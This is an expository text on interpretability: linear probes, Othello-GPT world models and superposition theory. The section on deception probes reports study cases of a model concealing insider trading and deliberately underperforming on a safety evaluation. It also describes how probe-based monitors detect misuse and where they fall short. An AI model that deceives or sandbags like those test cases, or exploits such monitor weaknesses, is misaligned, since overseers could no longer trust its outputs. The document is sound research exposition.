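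To find out whether the network used this board, they edited it. They picked a square and adjusted the activation vector $x$ by gradient descent until the probe reported the state they wanted:

$$x' = x - \alpha \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(p(x), B')}{\partial x}$$

Here $p$ is the probe, $B'$ is the altered board and $\mathcal{L}$ measures the mismatch between the probe's output and $B'$. Editing one layer was not enough because later layers still had access to the original board, so the researchers repeated the edit in each later layer. They then compared the network's top predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. The predictions contained an average of 2.68 errors without the edits and 0.12 with them. The edits worked even for boards that no legal game could produce, where the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06. This is strong evidence that the network chooses its moves partly from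 the board that the probe reads.

*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) found that the network stores the board linearly. It represents whether a disc belongs to the player about to move or to the opponent, rather than whether it is black or white. A linear probe reached 99.6% accuracy with the labels "mine", "yours" and "empty", compared with 75% with colour labels, which had made the representation seem nonlinear.

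The reason is that a disc is black if it is "mine" and black is to move, or "yours" and white is to move. The first probes succeeded because they had a hidden layer, which can compute this combination. A linear probe cannot, as in the earlier example of French and poetry. Both players also follow the same rules, so a network that represents discs as "mine" or "yours" needs to learn the rules only once.

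To change a disc from "yours" to "mine", Nanda and colleagues only had to add a multiple of the probe's "mine" direction to the residual stream in each layer. The average number of errors fell from 2.72 to 0.10, about as low as with the more elaborate method. They could also erase a disc by adding the "empty" direction.

Garg later compared both probes with a predictor based on who had placed each disc, ignoring all flips. It got 80% of the colours right, better than the linear colour probe. On the "mine" and "yours" labels, it got 81%, far below the linear probe's 99%. The network must therefore represent the effects of flips too.

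The internal board representation does not explain everything Othello-GPT does. From about the middle of the game, the network often computed the legal moves in a layer before the one where the whole board became readable. It may use shortcuts late in the game, when few squares are empty and most of them are legal moves. Editing the board representation still worked in these positions, so Nanda and colleagues suspect that the network has several ways to find a legal move.

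Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, reported that seven other language models also learned the board layout from lists of moves. Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, got a different result with chess. They trained 24 chess models and fitted a linear probe for the board to the last layer of each. They then played against the models, choosing legal moves that made the probe as inaccurate as possible. If the models relied on the board decoded by the probe, this should have led them into illegal moves. In some models, this strategy was less effective at producing illegal moves than playing the moves to which the model assigned the highest probability.

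When models trained on the larger datasets did play an illegal move under this attack, the move was usually illegal on the probe's board too (only 2% to 19% of these moves were legal there). The activations contained the information needed to avoid the mistake, but the models did not use it. Balogh and Jelasity conclude that the board states they extracted play no causal role in most of the models. However, they probed only the last layer, where a model may no longer use the board state, while the Othello edits changed earlier layers as well.

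### When a linear probe fails

Othello-GPT also shows how a failed probe can lead to the opposite mistake. The network represented the board linearly, but in terms that nobody had yet probed for, so someone relying on the linear colour probes alone could have concluded that it had no accurate representation of the board.

A linear probe can also fail because the network stores the property nonlinearly, because the researchers probed the wrong layer or token, or because features overlap. Shi and colleagues describe two rarely active features that share a single dimension. A simple nonlinear decoder can separate them almost perfectly, but a linear one cannot. A failed probe is therefore evidence only about the labels, layer and type of probe that the researchers chose.

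### Does a truth probe track truth?

It is harder to know what a truth probe has learned to detect. Marks and Tegmark's probes, described in the previous section, could tell true statements from false ones on subjects outside their training data, and Garg shows why this transfer matters. On the number comparisons, a classifier that saw only the text, and none of the model's activations, reached 97% to 99% accuracy when trained and tested on the same kind of statement, so a high probe score there shows almost nothing about what the probe detects. But when the text classifier was trained on number comparisons and tested on Spanish translations, its accuracy fell to 49%, while the published probes reached 97%, which the wording of the statements cannot explain.

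Other truth probes have transferred less well. In 2023, Levinstein and Herrmann tested two earlier methods and found that they failed to generalise in basic ways, for instance to statements containing "not". They also argued that such methods would probably not measure a model's beliefs even if it had any. A probe learns whatever separates the two groups of training statements, and many properties other than belief could also separate them.

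Marks and Tegmark used uncontroversial statements, so their results cannot show whether a probe detects what is true, what the model has learned as true, or what most people say. Testing this requires statements on which the three differ, such as a popular misconception that the model can correct when asked. A probe for common opinion should label the misconception true, while a probe for truth or for the model's own view should label it false. Distinguishing truth from the model's view requires statements that the model gets wrong. A probe has access to the world only through the network, so it would be surprising if it could reliably detect truths that the network had never learned.

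### Deception probes and monitors

Deception differs from falsehood, because a model can make a false statement by mistake or mislead someone with a true one. In 2025, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained linear probes for deception on the activations of Llama 3.3 70B. One training set contrasted instructions to be honest with instructions to be deceptive, and another used simple role-playing scenarios. They tested the probes on more realistic cases, such as the model concealing insider trading or deliberately underperforming on a safety evaluation. AUROCs ranged from 0.96 to 0.999. At a threshold that flagged 1% of ordinary chat responses, the probes flagged 95% to 99% of the deceptive responses in the test cases.

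This is impressive transfer from such artificial training data, but the researchers did not consider it good enough for a robust defence. A false-positive rate of 1% is also high if deception is rare. If 100 out of a million responses are deceptive, a probe that catches 95 of them would also flag about 10,000 honest responses, so fewer than one alarm in 100 would be real. The false-positive rate could be higher for honest conversations about lying or fraud, because the researchers set the threshold on chat unrelated to deception.

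Monitoring a model with a linear probe takes much less compute than running a second language model over the conversation, because the model has already computed the activations that the probe reads. For monitoring, it also matters less whether the model uses the property, as long as the probe remains accurate on the conversations it is used on.

Companies have begun to use probes in this way, mainly to detect misuse rather than deception. In January 2026, Anthropic described a system that combines linear probes with other classifiers to block attempts to obtain dangerous information. A lightweight first stage screens every conversation and passes suspicious ones to a stage that uses more compute. The system used about one-fortieth of the compute of a single large classifier that read every exchange, and it refused 0.05% of real traffic.

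Google DeepMind researchers reported the same month on probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Existing designs performed worse when prompts went from short to long. New designs handled long prompts better, but the probes also needed varied training data to handle other changes, such as conversations with several turns. Pairing a probe with a language model prompted to judge the same conversations gave the best accuracy for little compute. The company used these findings when it deployed probes in Gemini.

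## Superposition: how a layer can store more features than it has dimensions

A linear probe can miss a property that the activations contain if other features share its dimensions. Such sharing may be common, because a layer with $m$ dimensions has room for at most $m$ directions at right angles to one another, and a language model probably needs many more features than that. Superposition lets a layer store the extra features along overlapping directions. It relies on most features being sparse, meaning they are active on only a small share of inputs. Few texts mention Martin Luther King, for example, so a feature for him will rarely be active at the same time as the features that overlap with it.

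### Overlap and recovery

Shi and colleagues adopt a definition with two conditions, which Prieto and colleagues proposed in 2026. A set of features is in superposition if:

1. each feature's direction has a nonzero dot product with the direction of at least one other feature in the set, and
2. a single decoder can recover the strength of every feature in the set to within a chosen tolerance.

A decoder is any procedure that estimates the strengths of the features from the activation vector. If $f_i$ is the true strength of feature $i$ and $\hat f_i$ is the estimate, the share of variance that the decoder recovers is

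$$R_i^2 = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[(f_i - \hat f_i)^2\big]}{\text{Var}(f_i)}$$

This is 1 for perfect recovery and 0 for a decoder that does no better than always guessing the average.

Polysemantic neurons do not show that the first condition is met. In the earlier example of "cat" and "car", both neurons responded to both features, but the features' directions were at right angles, so their dot product was 0. A 45-degree rotation would give each feature its own neuron without changing that dot product.

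The two conditions can also hold for a set with fewer features than the layer has dimensions. To show that a layer stores more features than it has dimensions, researchers also have to count the recoverable features and find more than $m$.

### The toy model

In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage and colleagues trained small networks on artificial data, so they knew exactly what the features were. Each input is a list $f$ of $d$ feature strengths. Each strength is zero with probability $S$, and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. The network compresses the list into $m$ numbers and then tries to rebuild it:

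$$h = Wf, \qquad f' = \text{ReLU}(W^\top h + b)$$

Column $w_i$ of the matrix $W$ is the direction of feature $i$. The network uses the same matrix to read the features back, so its estimate of feature $i$ is $w_i \cdot h$ plus a bias, with negative totals set to zero. Training minimizes the squared error

$$L = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_i I_i\,(f_i - f'_i)^2\Big]$$

where the importance $I_i$ stands for how much the feature matters to the task. A floppy-ear detector would have a high importance in a network that classifies dog breeds. The toy network only stores features and does not compute new ones from them.

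For comparison, Elhage and colleagues trained the same network without the ReLU. With 20 features and 5 dimensions, this linear version always stored the five most important features at right angles to each other and dropped the other 15, however sparse the features were. The ReLU version did the same when every feature was always active. As the features became sparser, it began to store extra ones along overlapping directions, starting with the less important features. At high sparsity, all the features it stored were in superposition, including the most important ones.

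To see why the ReLU makes such a difference, take an input on which only feature $i$ is active, with strength 1. The error is

$$I_i\big(1 - \text{ReLU}(\lVert w_i \rVert^2 + b_i)\big)^2 + \sum_{j \neq i} I_j\,\text{ReLU}(w_j \cdot w_i + b_j)^2$$

The first term is the error in reading feature $i$ itself. The second is interference, where feature $i$ produces a false reading for other features. In the linear version, any overlap causes interference whenever feature $i$ is active. Making the features rarer reduces both this interference and the benefit of storing them by the same proportion, so superposition never becomes worthwhile.

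When only one feature is active, its overlap with another feature's direction produces a false reading of that other feature. If the dot product of the two directions is negative, the false reading is negative and the ReLU sets it to zero. With a negative bias, the ReLU can also remove small positive readings. The remaining errors mostly occur when several features are active together, which becomes rare much faster than the individual features do.

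### Two features on one axis

The smallest case has two features and one dimension. Suppose each feature is either absent (0) or present (1), and is present with probability $p$, independently of the other. The layer stores them in opposite directions, as $+1$ and $-1$, so that $h = f_1 - f_2$. The decoder estimates the first feature as $\text{ReLU}(h)$ and the second as $\text{ReLU}(-h)$:

| Features present | $h$ | Estimates | Squared error | Probability if $p = 0.05$ |
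|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0, 0 | 0 | 0.9025 |
| First only | 1 | 1, 0 | 0 | 0.0475 |
| Second only | −1 | 0, 1 | 0 | 0.0475 |
| Both | 0 | 0, 0 | 2 | 0.0025 |

The decoder is wrong only when both features are present, because they cancel out. The average total error is therefore $2p^2$, or 0.005. If the layer instead stored only the first feature, and the decoder always read the second as absent, the error would be $p$, or 0.05, which is ten times as large. Sharing the dimension gives the lower error whenever $p$ is below one half. Shi and colleagues, who work through this example, note that the comparison is slightly unfair, because guessing the dropped feature's average would be better than guessing zero. The error would then be $p(1-p)$, and sharing would be better only when $p$ is below one third.

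For each feature, the share of variance that the ReLU decoder recovers is

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{p^2}{p(1-p)} = 1 - \frac{p}{1-p}$$

which is about 0.95 at $p = 0.05$ and approaches 1 as the features become rarer. A linear decoder never gets above 0.5. Half the variance of $h$ comes from the other feature, and this remains true however rare the features are.

### Triangles, pentagons and other arrangements

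In two dimensions, a layer can store three features along directions 120 degrees apart:

$$w_1 = (1, 0), \qquad w_2 = \big(-\tfrac12, \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\big), \qquad w_3 = \big(-\tfrac12, -\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\big)$$

The dot product of any two of the three feature vectors is $-\tfrac12$. If only the first feature is active, with strength $t$, the three readouts are $t$, $-t/2$ and $-t/2$, and the ReLU turns them into $t$, 0 and 0. The decoder recovers any single active feature exactly, whatever its strength. If the first two features are both active with strength 1, the readouts are $\tfrac12$, $\tfrac12$ and $-1$, so the decoder identifies the right features but halves their strengths. If all three are equally active, their vectors add up to zero. The layer's activation vector is then the same as when no feature is active, so no decoder can tell the two cases apart.

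*Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with colours. If the three directions stand for red, green and blue, a dark red with strengths $(\tfrac13, 0, 0)$ has the same activation vector as a salmon pink with strengths $(1, \tfrac23, \tfrac23)$, because adding equal amounts of all three colours doesn't change the vector. If we also know that the features are sparse, in this case that at most two colours are present, the vector can only represent the dark red.

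Five features can share a plane if their directions point to the corners of a regular pentagon. Each direction has a dot product of about $0.31$ with its two neighbours and about $-0.81$ with the other two. The negative dot products are harmless when only one feature is active. A bias of $-0.31$ would remove the false readings for the neighbours, but would also lower the active feature's reading from 1 to 0.69. In the trained networks, longer feature vectors partly compensate for this.

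Elhage and colleagues found all these arrangements in trained networks. When they trained a network with two dimensions to store five features of different importance, it stored only two if the features were always active. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, as two opposite pairs at right angles to each other. At 90%, it stored all five as a pentagon.

A feature's capacity measures how large a share of a dimension it has:

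$$C_i = \frac{\lVert w_i \rVert^4}{\sum_j (w_i \cdot w_j)^2}$$

The sum in the denominator includes feature $i$ itself, so the capacity is 1 if the feature's direction is at right angles to all the others, and lower if it overlaps with any of them. The capacities of all the features can never add up to more than $m$. In regular arrangements, every feature has the same capacity:

| Arrangement | Features | Dimensions | Capacity of each |
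|---|---|---|---|
| Dedicated dimension | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Tetrahedron | 4 | 3 | 3/4 |
| Triangle | 3 | 2 | 2/3 |
| Opposite pair | 2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Pentagon | 5 | 2 | 2/5 |
| Square antiprism (a cube with one face twisted) | 8 | 3 | 3/8 |

In networks with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions, the capacities clustered around these fractions instead of varying smoothly with sparsity. Opposite pairs were the main arrangement over a wide range of sparsity. Larger groups often split into smaller ones at right angles to each other, which prevents interference between them. For instance, five features in three dimensions formed a triangle and a pair, which use $3 \times \tfrac23 + 2 \times \tfrac12 = 3$ dimensions.

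Elhage and colleagues suspected that such neat shapes were at least partly specific to the toy model. Real features differ in importance and tend to occur together, as fur, ears and eyes do. When two features in the toy model were always active together, training tended to place them at right angles, and when they were never active together, it placed them in opposite directions. If there was too little room for two features that occurred together, the network sometimes stored only their sum, so a single direction can represent a mixture of two features.

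### Dedicated, shared or dropped

A feature in the toy model can get its own dimension, share one or more dimensions with other features, or not be stored at all. Elhage and colleagues mapped these outcomes for two features and one dimension, varying how often the features were active and how important the second was relative to the first. They called the map a phase diagram, after the charts that show whether water is ice, liquid or steam at a given temperature and pressure.

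The example with $+1$ and $-1$ gives a simplified version of the diagram. If the first feature has importance 1 and the second has importance $I$, the weighted errors are:

| What the layer stores | Weighted error |
|---|---|
| First feature only | $I p$ |
| Second feature only | $p$ |
| Both, in opposite directions | $(1 + I)\,p^2$ |

Sharing gives the lowest error when

$$p < \frac{\min(1, I)}{1 + I}$$

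If the two features are equally important, the layer should store both in the same dimension when $p$ is below 0.5. If the second feature is a tenth as important as the first, $p$ has to be below about 0.09. At $p = 0.2$, the layer should drop the second feature, because storing it would harm the first feature more than it would help. If the second feature is ten times as important as the first, the limit is again about 0.09, but above it the layer should drop the first feature.

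The boundaries are sharp because the best arrangement changes abruptly where two of these error curves cross. Elhage and colleagues also saw abrupt changes in trained networks, but their features varied in strength, which shifts the boundaries. With five features in a plane, making one gradually rarer first squeezed the pentagon they formed. Once that feature was about 2.5 times rarer than the others, the best arrangement became two pairs of opposing features, with the rare feature dropped.

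The paper's theoretical diagram compared only the three natural arrangements. In a comment published with the paper, Tom McGrath calculated the expected error exactly for a version without a bias. He found that when both features are important and often active, the layer can also store them in the same direction, which confuses one with the other.

*Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues, 2022) explains these outcomes by treating capacity as a fixed total divided among features. Training should allocate the layer's $m$ dimensions wherever a little more capacity reduces the error most. For features that share dimensions, a little more capacity must reduce the error equally, since otherwise moving some from one feature to another would lower the error. A feature gets a full dimension if, even at a capacity of 1, more capacity would reduce the error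 by more than this shared rate. It gets none if, even at zero, more capacity would reduce the error by less.

Sharing a dimension between two features also requires diminishing returns, meaning that the first half of the dimension is worth more to a feature than the second half. If the second half is worth more, it is better to give one feature the whole dimension and the other nothing.

Scherlis and colleagues worked out when returns diminish in a different toy model, whose task is to compute a weighted sum of the squares of its features, $\sum_i v_i x_i^2$, with fewer neurons than features. The answer depends on the fourth moment of the features, or more precisely on their kurtosis:

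$$\kappa = \frac{\mathbb{E}[x^4]}{\mathbb{E}[x^2]^2}$$

Kurtosis is high for a quantity that is usually near zero but occasionally large, and it equals 3 for a normal distribution. Features share dimensions only if $\kappa$ is above 3, and then only if their importance $v_i$ lies in the range

$$\frac{2\lambda}{\kappa - 1} < v_i < \lambda$$

where $\lambda$ is a cutoff that rises when there are fewer dimensions to go round. Features above the range get their own dimension, and features below it get nothing. At $\kappa = 3$ the range shrinks to nothing.

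If a feature is active with probability $p$, and its active values are uniformly distributed over an interval centered on zero, its kurtosis is $9/(5p)$. This exceeds 3 when $p$ is below 0.6. At $p = 0.05$, the kurtosis is 36, and features with importance between about $0.06\lambda$ and $\lambda$ share dimensions. Sparsity therefore encourages superposition here by raising the kurtosis.

The exact threshold is specific to this model, but Scherlis and colleagues found diagrams of the same general shape when they trained versions with ReLU and another common nonlinearity. The geometry differed, with their features forming one large group instead of separate pairs and triangles. A single group would make neurons harder to interpret, because no rotation could limit each neuron to a few features.

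### How much overlap is unavoidable

If $d$ directions of length one share $m$ dimensions, and $d$ is larger than $m$, some pair must overlap by at least

$$\max_{i \neq j} |w_i \cdot w_j| \;\geq\; \sqrt{\frac{d - m}{m(d-1)}}$$

This is the Welch bound, from 1974. For 1,000 features in 100 dimensions, it is $\sqrt{900/99{,}900}$, or about 0.095, which is an angle of about 84.6 degrees. Three directions in two dimensions must overlap by at least 0.5, and the triangle meets this bound exactly.

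An overlap of 0.095 is small for one pair, but interference adds up. Suppose ten features are active with strength 1, and each has an overlap of 0.095 with the direction of an eleventh, inactive feature. If all the overlaps are positive, the readout for the inactive feature is 0.95, almost the 1 it would be if the feature were active with the same strength. If their signs are random, they mostly cancel, and the typical false reading is about 0.3.

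If directions can overlap slightly, the number that fit grows exponentially with $m$ for any fixed limit on the overlap. This follows from the Johnson-Lindenstrauss lemma, and it is one reason Elhage and colleagues thought superposition was plausible. But small overlaps between pairs do not guarantee that a decoder can recover combinations of features. The triangle's directions are as far apart as three directions in a plane can be, but they cancel out when all three features are equally active.

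### How wide a layer must be

How many dimensions a layer needs depends on how many of the $d$ features are active at once, which we can call $k$, and on the decoder. Garg and colleagues studied the case in which a single linear readout must recover every combination of up to $k$ features, with strengths between $-1$ and 1, to within a fixed error $\varepsilon$. They proved that a width proportional to $k^2 \log d$ is enough, and that the layer needs at least a width proportional to

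$$\frac{k^2}{\log k}\,\log\frac{d}{k}$$

The first result comes from choosing directions at random. If every pair of directions overlaps by less than $\varepsilon/k$, then $k$ active features together change any readout by less than $\varepsilon$. Typical overlaps between random directions in $m$ dimensions shrink as $1/\sqrt{m}$, so halving the allowed overlap takes about four times as many dimensions. The required width therefore grows as $k^2$.

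The second result is harder to prove because the direction $v_i$ that reads a feature can differ from the direction $w_i$ that stores it. The proof uses the table of dot products $v_i \cdot w_j$, which should be close to 1 on the diagonal and close to 0 everywhere else. But the table has rank at most $m$, and a theorem by Alon implies that a low-rank table with ones on its diagonal must have a large entry off the diagonal. Garg and colleagues apply this to every large subset of the features and conclude that some readout must have at least $2k$ such entries. At least $k$ of these have the same sign, so if those $k$ features are all active, their interference adds up to more than the allowed error.

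Nonlinear decoders can do much better. Compressed sensing, a branch of mathematics that studies how to recover sparse signals from a small number of measurements, offers a method called basis pursuit. Among all the lists of feature strengths that would produce the observed activation vector, it chooses the one with the smallest total:

$$\hat f = \arg\min_{f'} \sum_i |f'_i| \quad \text{such that} \quad W f' = h$$

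This favours explanations that involve few features. It recovers every combination of $k$ features exactly if the directions make $W$ roughly preserve the distances between sparse lists, as random directions very probably do. The width needs to be proportional only to $k \log(d/k)$.

The table compares the formulas for a million features, leaving out constant factors. The numbers show how the width grows and should not be read as actual widths:

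| Decoder | Sufficient width | 10 active features | 20 active features |
|---|---|---|---|
| One linear readout | $k^2 \log d$ | 1,400 | 5,500 |
| Basis pursuit | $k \log(d/k)$ | 120 | 220 |

A network's next layer can't run basis pursuit in one step. It can take a weighted sum, add a bias and apply a ReLU, but Garg and colleagues show that a bias and nonlinearity barely reduce the width needed. The ReLU helped much more in the example of two features on one axis because that decoder was allowed to fail when both features were present, which was rare. Garg and colleagues require the decoder to work for every combination of features.

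Ivanitskiy and colleagues studied when the toy model's ReLU readout can identify which features are present, treating each feature as either present or absent. If the readout must succeed on every combination, the number $k$ of active features it can handle is proportional to about $\sqrt{m}$, so the width $m$ must again grow roughly with $k^2$. If the active features are chosen at random and the readout only has to succeed with high probability, it can handle a number proportional to $m/\log d$. The required width is then roughly $k \log d$, close to that of basis pursuit. A network that tolerates occasional mistakes may therefore store many more features than the worst case suggests.

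Trained toy models seem to follow a similar rule. According to *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026), they switch from storing some features to storing all of them at a critical width, which grows with the number of active features in the same way as the width needed for compressed sensing.

Superposition also complicates comparisons between networks. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition* (Liu, Issa and colleagues, 2026) shows that two networks can store identical features and still score low on standard similarity measures, because each packs the features into its dimensions differently. If the feature directions in both networks are random, the similarity is only about $m/d$, the ratio of dimensions to features, or 0.1 for 1,000 features in 100 dimensions. Two networks that share only some features can even score higher than two with identical features, if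 the pair with identical features packs them more tightly. A low score is therefore weak evidence against the claim that different networks learn the same features.

### Polysemantic neurons without a shortage of dimensions

Neurons can become polysemantic even when there are enough of them for every feature to have its own. Lecomte, Thaman and colleagues call this incidental polysemanticity in *What Causes Polysemanticity?* (2024) and trace it to the network's random initial weights.

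*Incidental polysemanticity* describes a toy model similar to that of Elhage and colleagues, but with at least as many neurons as features and a penalty on the total size of the activations. The penalty shrinks all of a feature's weights by the same amount, while the benefit of storing the feature makes larger weights grow faster. Usually only the largest weight remains, so the feature ends up on a single neuron. Two unrelated features may, by chance, start with their largest weights on the same neuron.

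If the two weights have the same sign, the features interfere, and training removes at least one of them from the neuron. If the signs are opposite, the ReLU removes the interference and both features stay. The pair then meets both conditions for superposition, even though the features did not have to share a neuron.

With $d$ features and $m$ neurons, there are about $d^2/2$ pairs of features. Each pair has a $1/m$ chance of starting on the same neuron, and half of those have opposite signs, so the expected number of polysemantic neurons is about

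$$\frac{d^2}{4m}$$

For 256 features, this formula gives 64 polysemantic neurons in a layer of 256 neurons, and still about 4 in a layer of 4,096. Experimental results closely followed the formula over this range. Removing incidental polysemanticity by adding neurons would therefore require on the order of the square of the number of features. It might take fewer neurons to copy a polysemantic neuron, halve the outgoing weights of both copies, add a little noise to their incoming weights, and continue training in the hope that each copy specialises in one feature. The researchers proposed this but did not report testing it.

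The toy model makes it unusually easy for features to share a neuron, because only one feature is active on each training input and two features on the same neuron never cancel out. If features sometimes occurred together, sharing would increase the error, and training might separate them. The penalty on activations is also uncommon in practice, though Lecomte and colleagues found that noise in the neurons can have a similar effect. Nobody knows how much of the polysemanticity in real networks is incidental.

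Changing a network's initial parameters can also reduce polysemanticity. *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models* (2022) initialized the neurons of a small network with negative biases, then trained it to decode features. After training, many of the neurons each responded to a single feature, even when there were fewer neurons than features, and the network's error was no higher than without the negative initial biases.

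## Evidence for superposition in trained networks, and computing with shared neurons

In a toy model, researchers choose the features, so they can count how many a layer stores. Superposition is much harder to demonstrate in a language model because nobody has a complete list of its features. The evidence consists of observed cases of features sharing neurons or dimensions, and broader patterns that superposition would explain.

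### Compound words in the Pythia models

Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, searched for superposition in seven Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They tested for more than 100 features, using probes limited to a few neurons in an MLP layer.

Some of these features detected compound words. A language model receives "social security" as two tokens, and has to detect the combination because it means something different from either word alone. A model can't give every such phrase its own neuron, but the phrases are well suited to superposition because only one two-word phrase can end at any given token, so two of them never interfere by being active together.

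The researchers chose 21 compound words and compared text ending in the whole phrase with text ending in only one of its words in the same position. Many single neurons in early layers separated the two groups almost perfectly, but on a much larger collection of text these neurons also responded to a huge variety of unrelated phrases. Adding the activations of three neurons still separated "social security" almost perfectly from every other combination of tokens in the data. Each of the three also responded to other phrases, sometimes more strongly, but few other phrases activated all three.

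Two further results support this interpretation. In theoretical constructions, neurons in superposition have large input weights and negative biases, which suppress weak false signals. Gurnee and colleagues found this combination mainly in the first quarter of the layers. They also found that single neurons detected the compound words better than random directions did, which suggests the features were not simply rotated away from the neuron axes.

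Other features seemed to have their own neurons. Each model had a neuron in its middle layers that responded almost only to French text. Setting this neuron to zero raised the loss (prediction error) on French text by an average of 8% in the 70-million-parameter model but only 0.2% in the 6.9-billion-parameter one. Loss on other languages barely changed. The larger model has about 524,000 neurons, compared with 12,000 in the smaller one, and probably has more ways to detect French. Removing single neurons that tracked facts about people, such as their occupation, barely affected the models' answers about those facts, even though probes could read the facts from those neurons.

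Even without superposition, several neurons together can predict a feature better than one. A model might have separate neurons for "living", "female" and "plays soccer", and a probe for living female soccer players would need all three. Gurnee and colleagues call this composition. It explains the compound-word neurons less well, since they respond to so many unrelated phrases. But conclusive proof of superposition would require identifying more features than neurons, and the study tested for far too few features to do that. The researchers still consider it evident that models have more features than neurons, partly on the plausible but uncounted grounds that GPT-3 can probably recognise more people's names than it has neurons (roughly 5 million).

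### The senses of a word

An earlier study did find more directions than dimensions, though in word embeddings rather than in the layers of a language model. Arora, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy*, studied embeddings that give each word a single vector, whatever its context. The word "tie" can mean a piece of clothing, a drawn match or the act of fastening something. They proposed that its vector is a weighted sum of the vectors that the separate senses would have:

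$$v_{\text{tie}} \approx \alpha_1 v_{\text{tie1}} + \alpha_2 v_{\text{tie2}} + \alpha_3 v_{\text{tie3}}$$

Under a simple statistical model of text, they proved that each weight is the share of the word's occurrences that have that sense.

To test this, they invented words with two known senses. They picked random pairs of words, replaced every occurrence of both words in each pair with a single new word throughout Wikipedia, and trained a vector for the new word. With 1,000 pairs and GloVe, a standard embedding method, the trained vectors had an average cosine similarity of 0.91 with the predicted ones (1 means two vectors point the same way). The similarity was still 0.77 with 30,000 pairs, which replaced about 90% of the vocabulary.

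The senses of real words are not known in advance, so Arora and colleagues used sparse coding, a method for finding a set of directions such that each word's vector is approximately a sum of a few of them. They used about 2,000 directions for 300-dimensional vectors, and at most five directions per word. The five for "tie" lay near words for clothing, sports seasons, match scores, electrical wiring and, apparently by mistake, opera singers. Runs with different random starting points found largely the same directions, so most of the directions probably reflect real structure in the vectors, though about 100 seemed meaningless.

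This is good evidence that vectors can combine many more meaningful directions than they have dimensions, but weaker evidence that networks share dimensions to save space. Training fits a single vector to all of a word's contexts, so the word's different senses would be mixed together even if there were plenty of dimensions.

### Does superposition explain why larger models do better?

As language models grow, their loss falls approximately as a power of their size, a pattern known as a scaling law. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, propose that interference is part of the reason. They used a toy model much like Elhage and colleagues', but made some features more common than others and varied the training to get more or less superposition.

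With little superposition, the loss comes mainly from the features that the layer drops, so it depends on how common those features are. If the $i$-th most common feature has a frequency proportional to $1/i^\alpha$, with $\alpha$ above 1, the loss falls as $1/m^{\alpha-1}$, where $m$ is the width of the layer. With strong superposition, the layer stores every feature and the loss comes from interference between them. The squared dot product of two random unit vectors averages $1/m$, so the squared error should halve when the width doubles. In the toy model, the loss fell roughly as $1/m$ for a wide range of feature frequencies, and faster when a few features were much more common than the rest.

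Liu and colleagues then examined four families of language models with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. They treated each token in the vocabulary as a feature and measured the overlaps between token directions in the final matrix, which produces the score for each token. The average squared overlap fell roughly as $1/m$. They also fitted the models' total loss with

$$L = \frac{C}{m^{a}} + L_0$$

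where $L_0$ is the part that does not depend on model size. The exponent $a$ came out at $0.91 \pm 0.04$, close to the predicted value of 1.

The match is suggestive, but other explanations are possible. Random directions would also have overlaps that fall as $1/m$, so this scaling is weak evidence about what training does. Liu and colleagues measured overlaps only in the final matrix, whereas the loss depends on the whole model. Wider models also tend to have more layers, and the researchers have to assume that the extra layers reduce the loss at a similar rate. A stronger test would change the amount of interference in a language model without changing its size, and check whether the loss changes as predicted.

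### Interference and adversarial examples

Superposition might also help explain why slight changes to an input can fool a network. Sparse features usually interfere little with one another, but an attacker can change the input to slightly activate many features whose overlaps all push the same readout in the same direction. Elhage and colleagues found that their toy model became more than three times as vulnerable to such changes as superposition formed.

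Gorton and Lewis argued in 2025 that superposition may be a primary cause of adversarial examples. Shi and colleagues describe experiments by Stevinson and colleagues (2026) that tested this idea in small classifiers with a narrow layer. Successful attacks closely followed the direction predicted from the overlaps between features. Attacks designed for one network were also more likely to work on another if their features were arranged similarly. When the researchers made the layer wide enough for every class to have a direction at right angles to the others, the attacks stopped working.

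These controls show that interference can cause adversarial examples, at least in small networks, but not that it causes most of them in large networks, where researchers have to estimate the amount of superposition indirectly. Gorton and Lewis found that sparse autoencoders reconstructed the activations of more robust image classifiers more accurately, which they took as a sign of less superposition. Using a different estimate, Bereska and colleagues (2025) found that the number of features in a network can increase as it becomes more robust.

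### Circles for days and months

All of this assumes that each feature has a single direction, but some properties do not seem to fit that description. In 2025, Engels and colleagues found that language models arrange the days of the week in a circle within a two-dimensional plane, and do the same with the months of the year. If Monday is at the start of the circle, day number $n$ after Monday has the coordinates

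$$\big(\cos(2\pi n/7),\ \sin(2\pi n/7)\big)$$

The two coordinates together identify the day, and counting forward by a fixed number of days is a rotation in the plane. No single projection measures how far through the week a day is. For example, Tuesday and Sunday both have a value of about 0.62 on the first axis. When the researchers replaced a model's activations in this plane with those for a different day or month, its answers to simple questions changed. The models therefore use the information in the plane, at least for those questions.

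It is less clear whether the circle is one feature. Each day may instead be a separate feature with its own direction, and training may have arranged the seven directions in a circle because the features are correlated. Prieto and colleagues (2026) found that small networks with too few dimensions can produce such circles when trained on correlated features. The replacement experiments cannot distinguish between these explanations, because moving the activation to another point on the circle should change the answer in either case.

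The choice affects whether the plane is an example of superposition, because seven separate features would have to share its two dimensions, while one circular feature would not need to share them with anything. Properties other than days and months also have curved arrangements. For example, a language model's count of the characters in a line of text follows a curve through several dimensions.

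### Computing takes more room than storing

The toy models in the previous section only stored features, but a network also has to compute new ones. To detect "social security", for example, it has to combine information about two tokens. Computation in superposition means computing more such functions than a layer has neurons.

Elhage and colleagues demonstrated this with a small network that had to output the absolute value of every feature. Separate circuits would use two neurons per feature, since

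$$|x| = \text{ReLU}(x) + \text{ReLU}(-x)$$

When the features were sparse, the trained network shared neurons between them. If a neuron raised the wrong output, another neuron could push that output below zero, and a final ReLU then removed the error.

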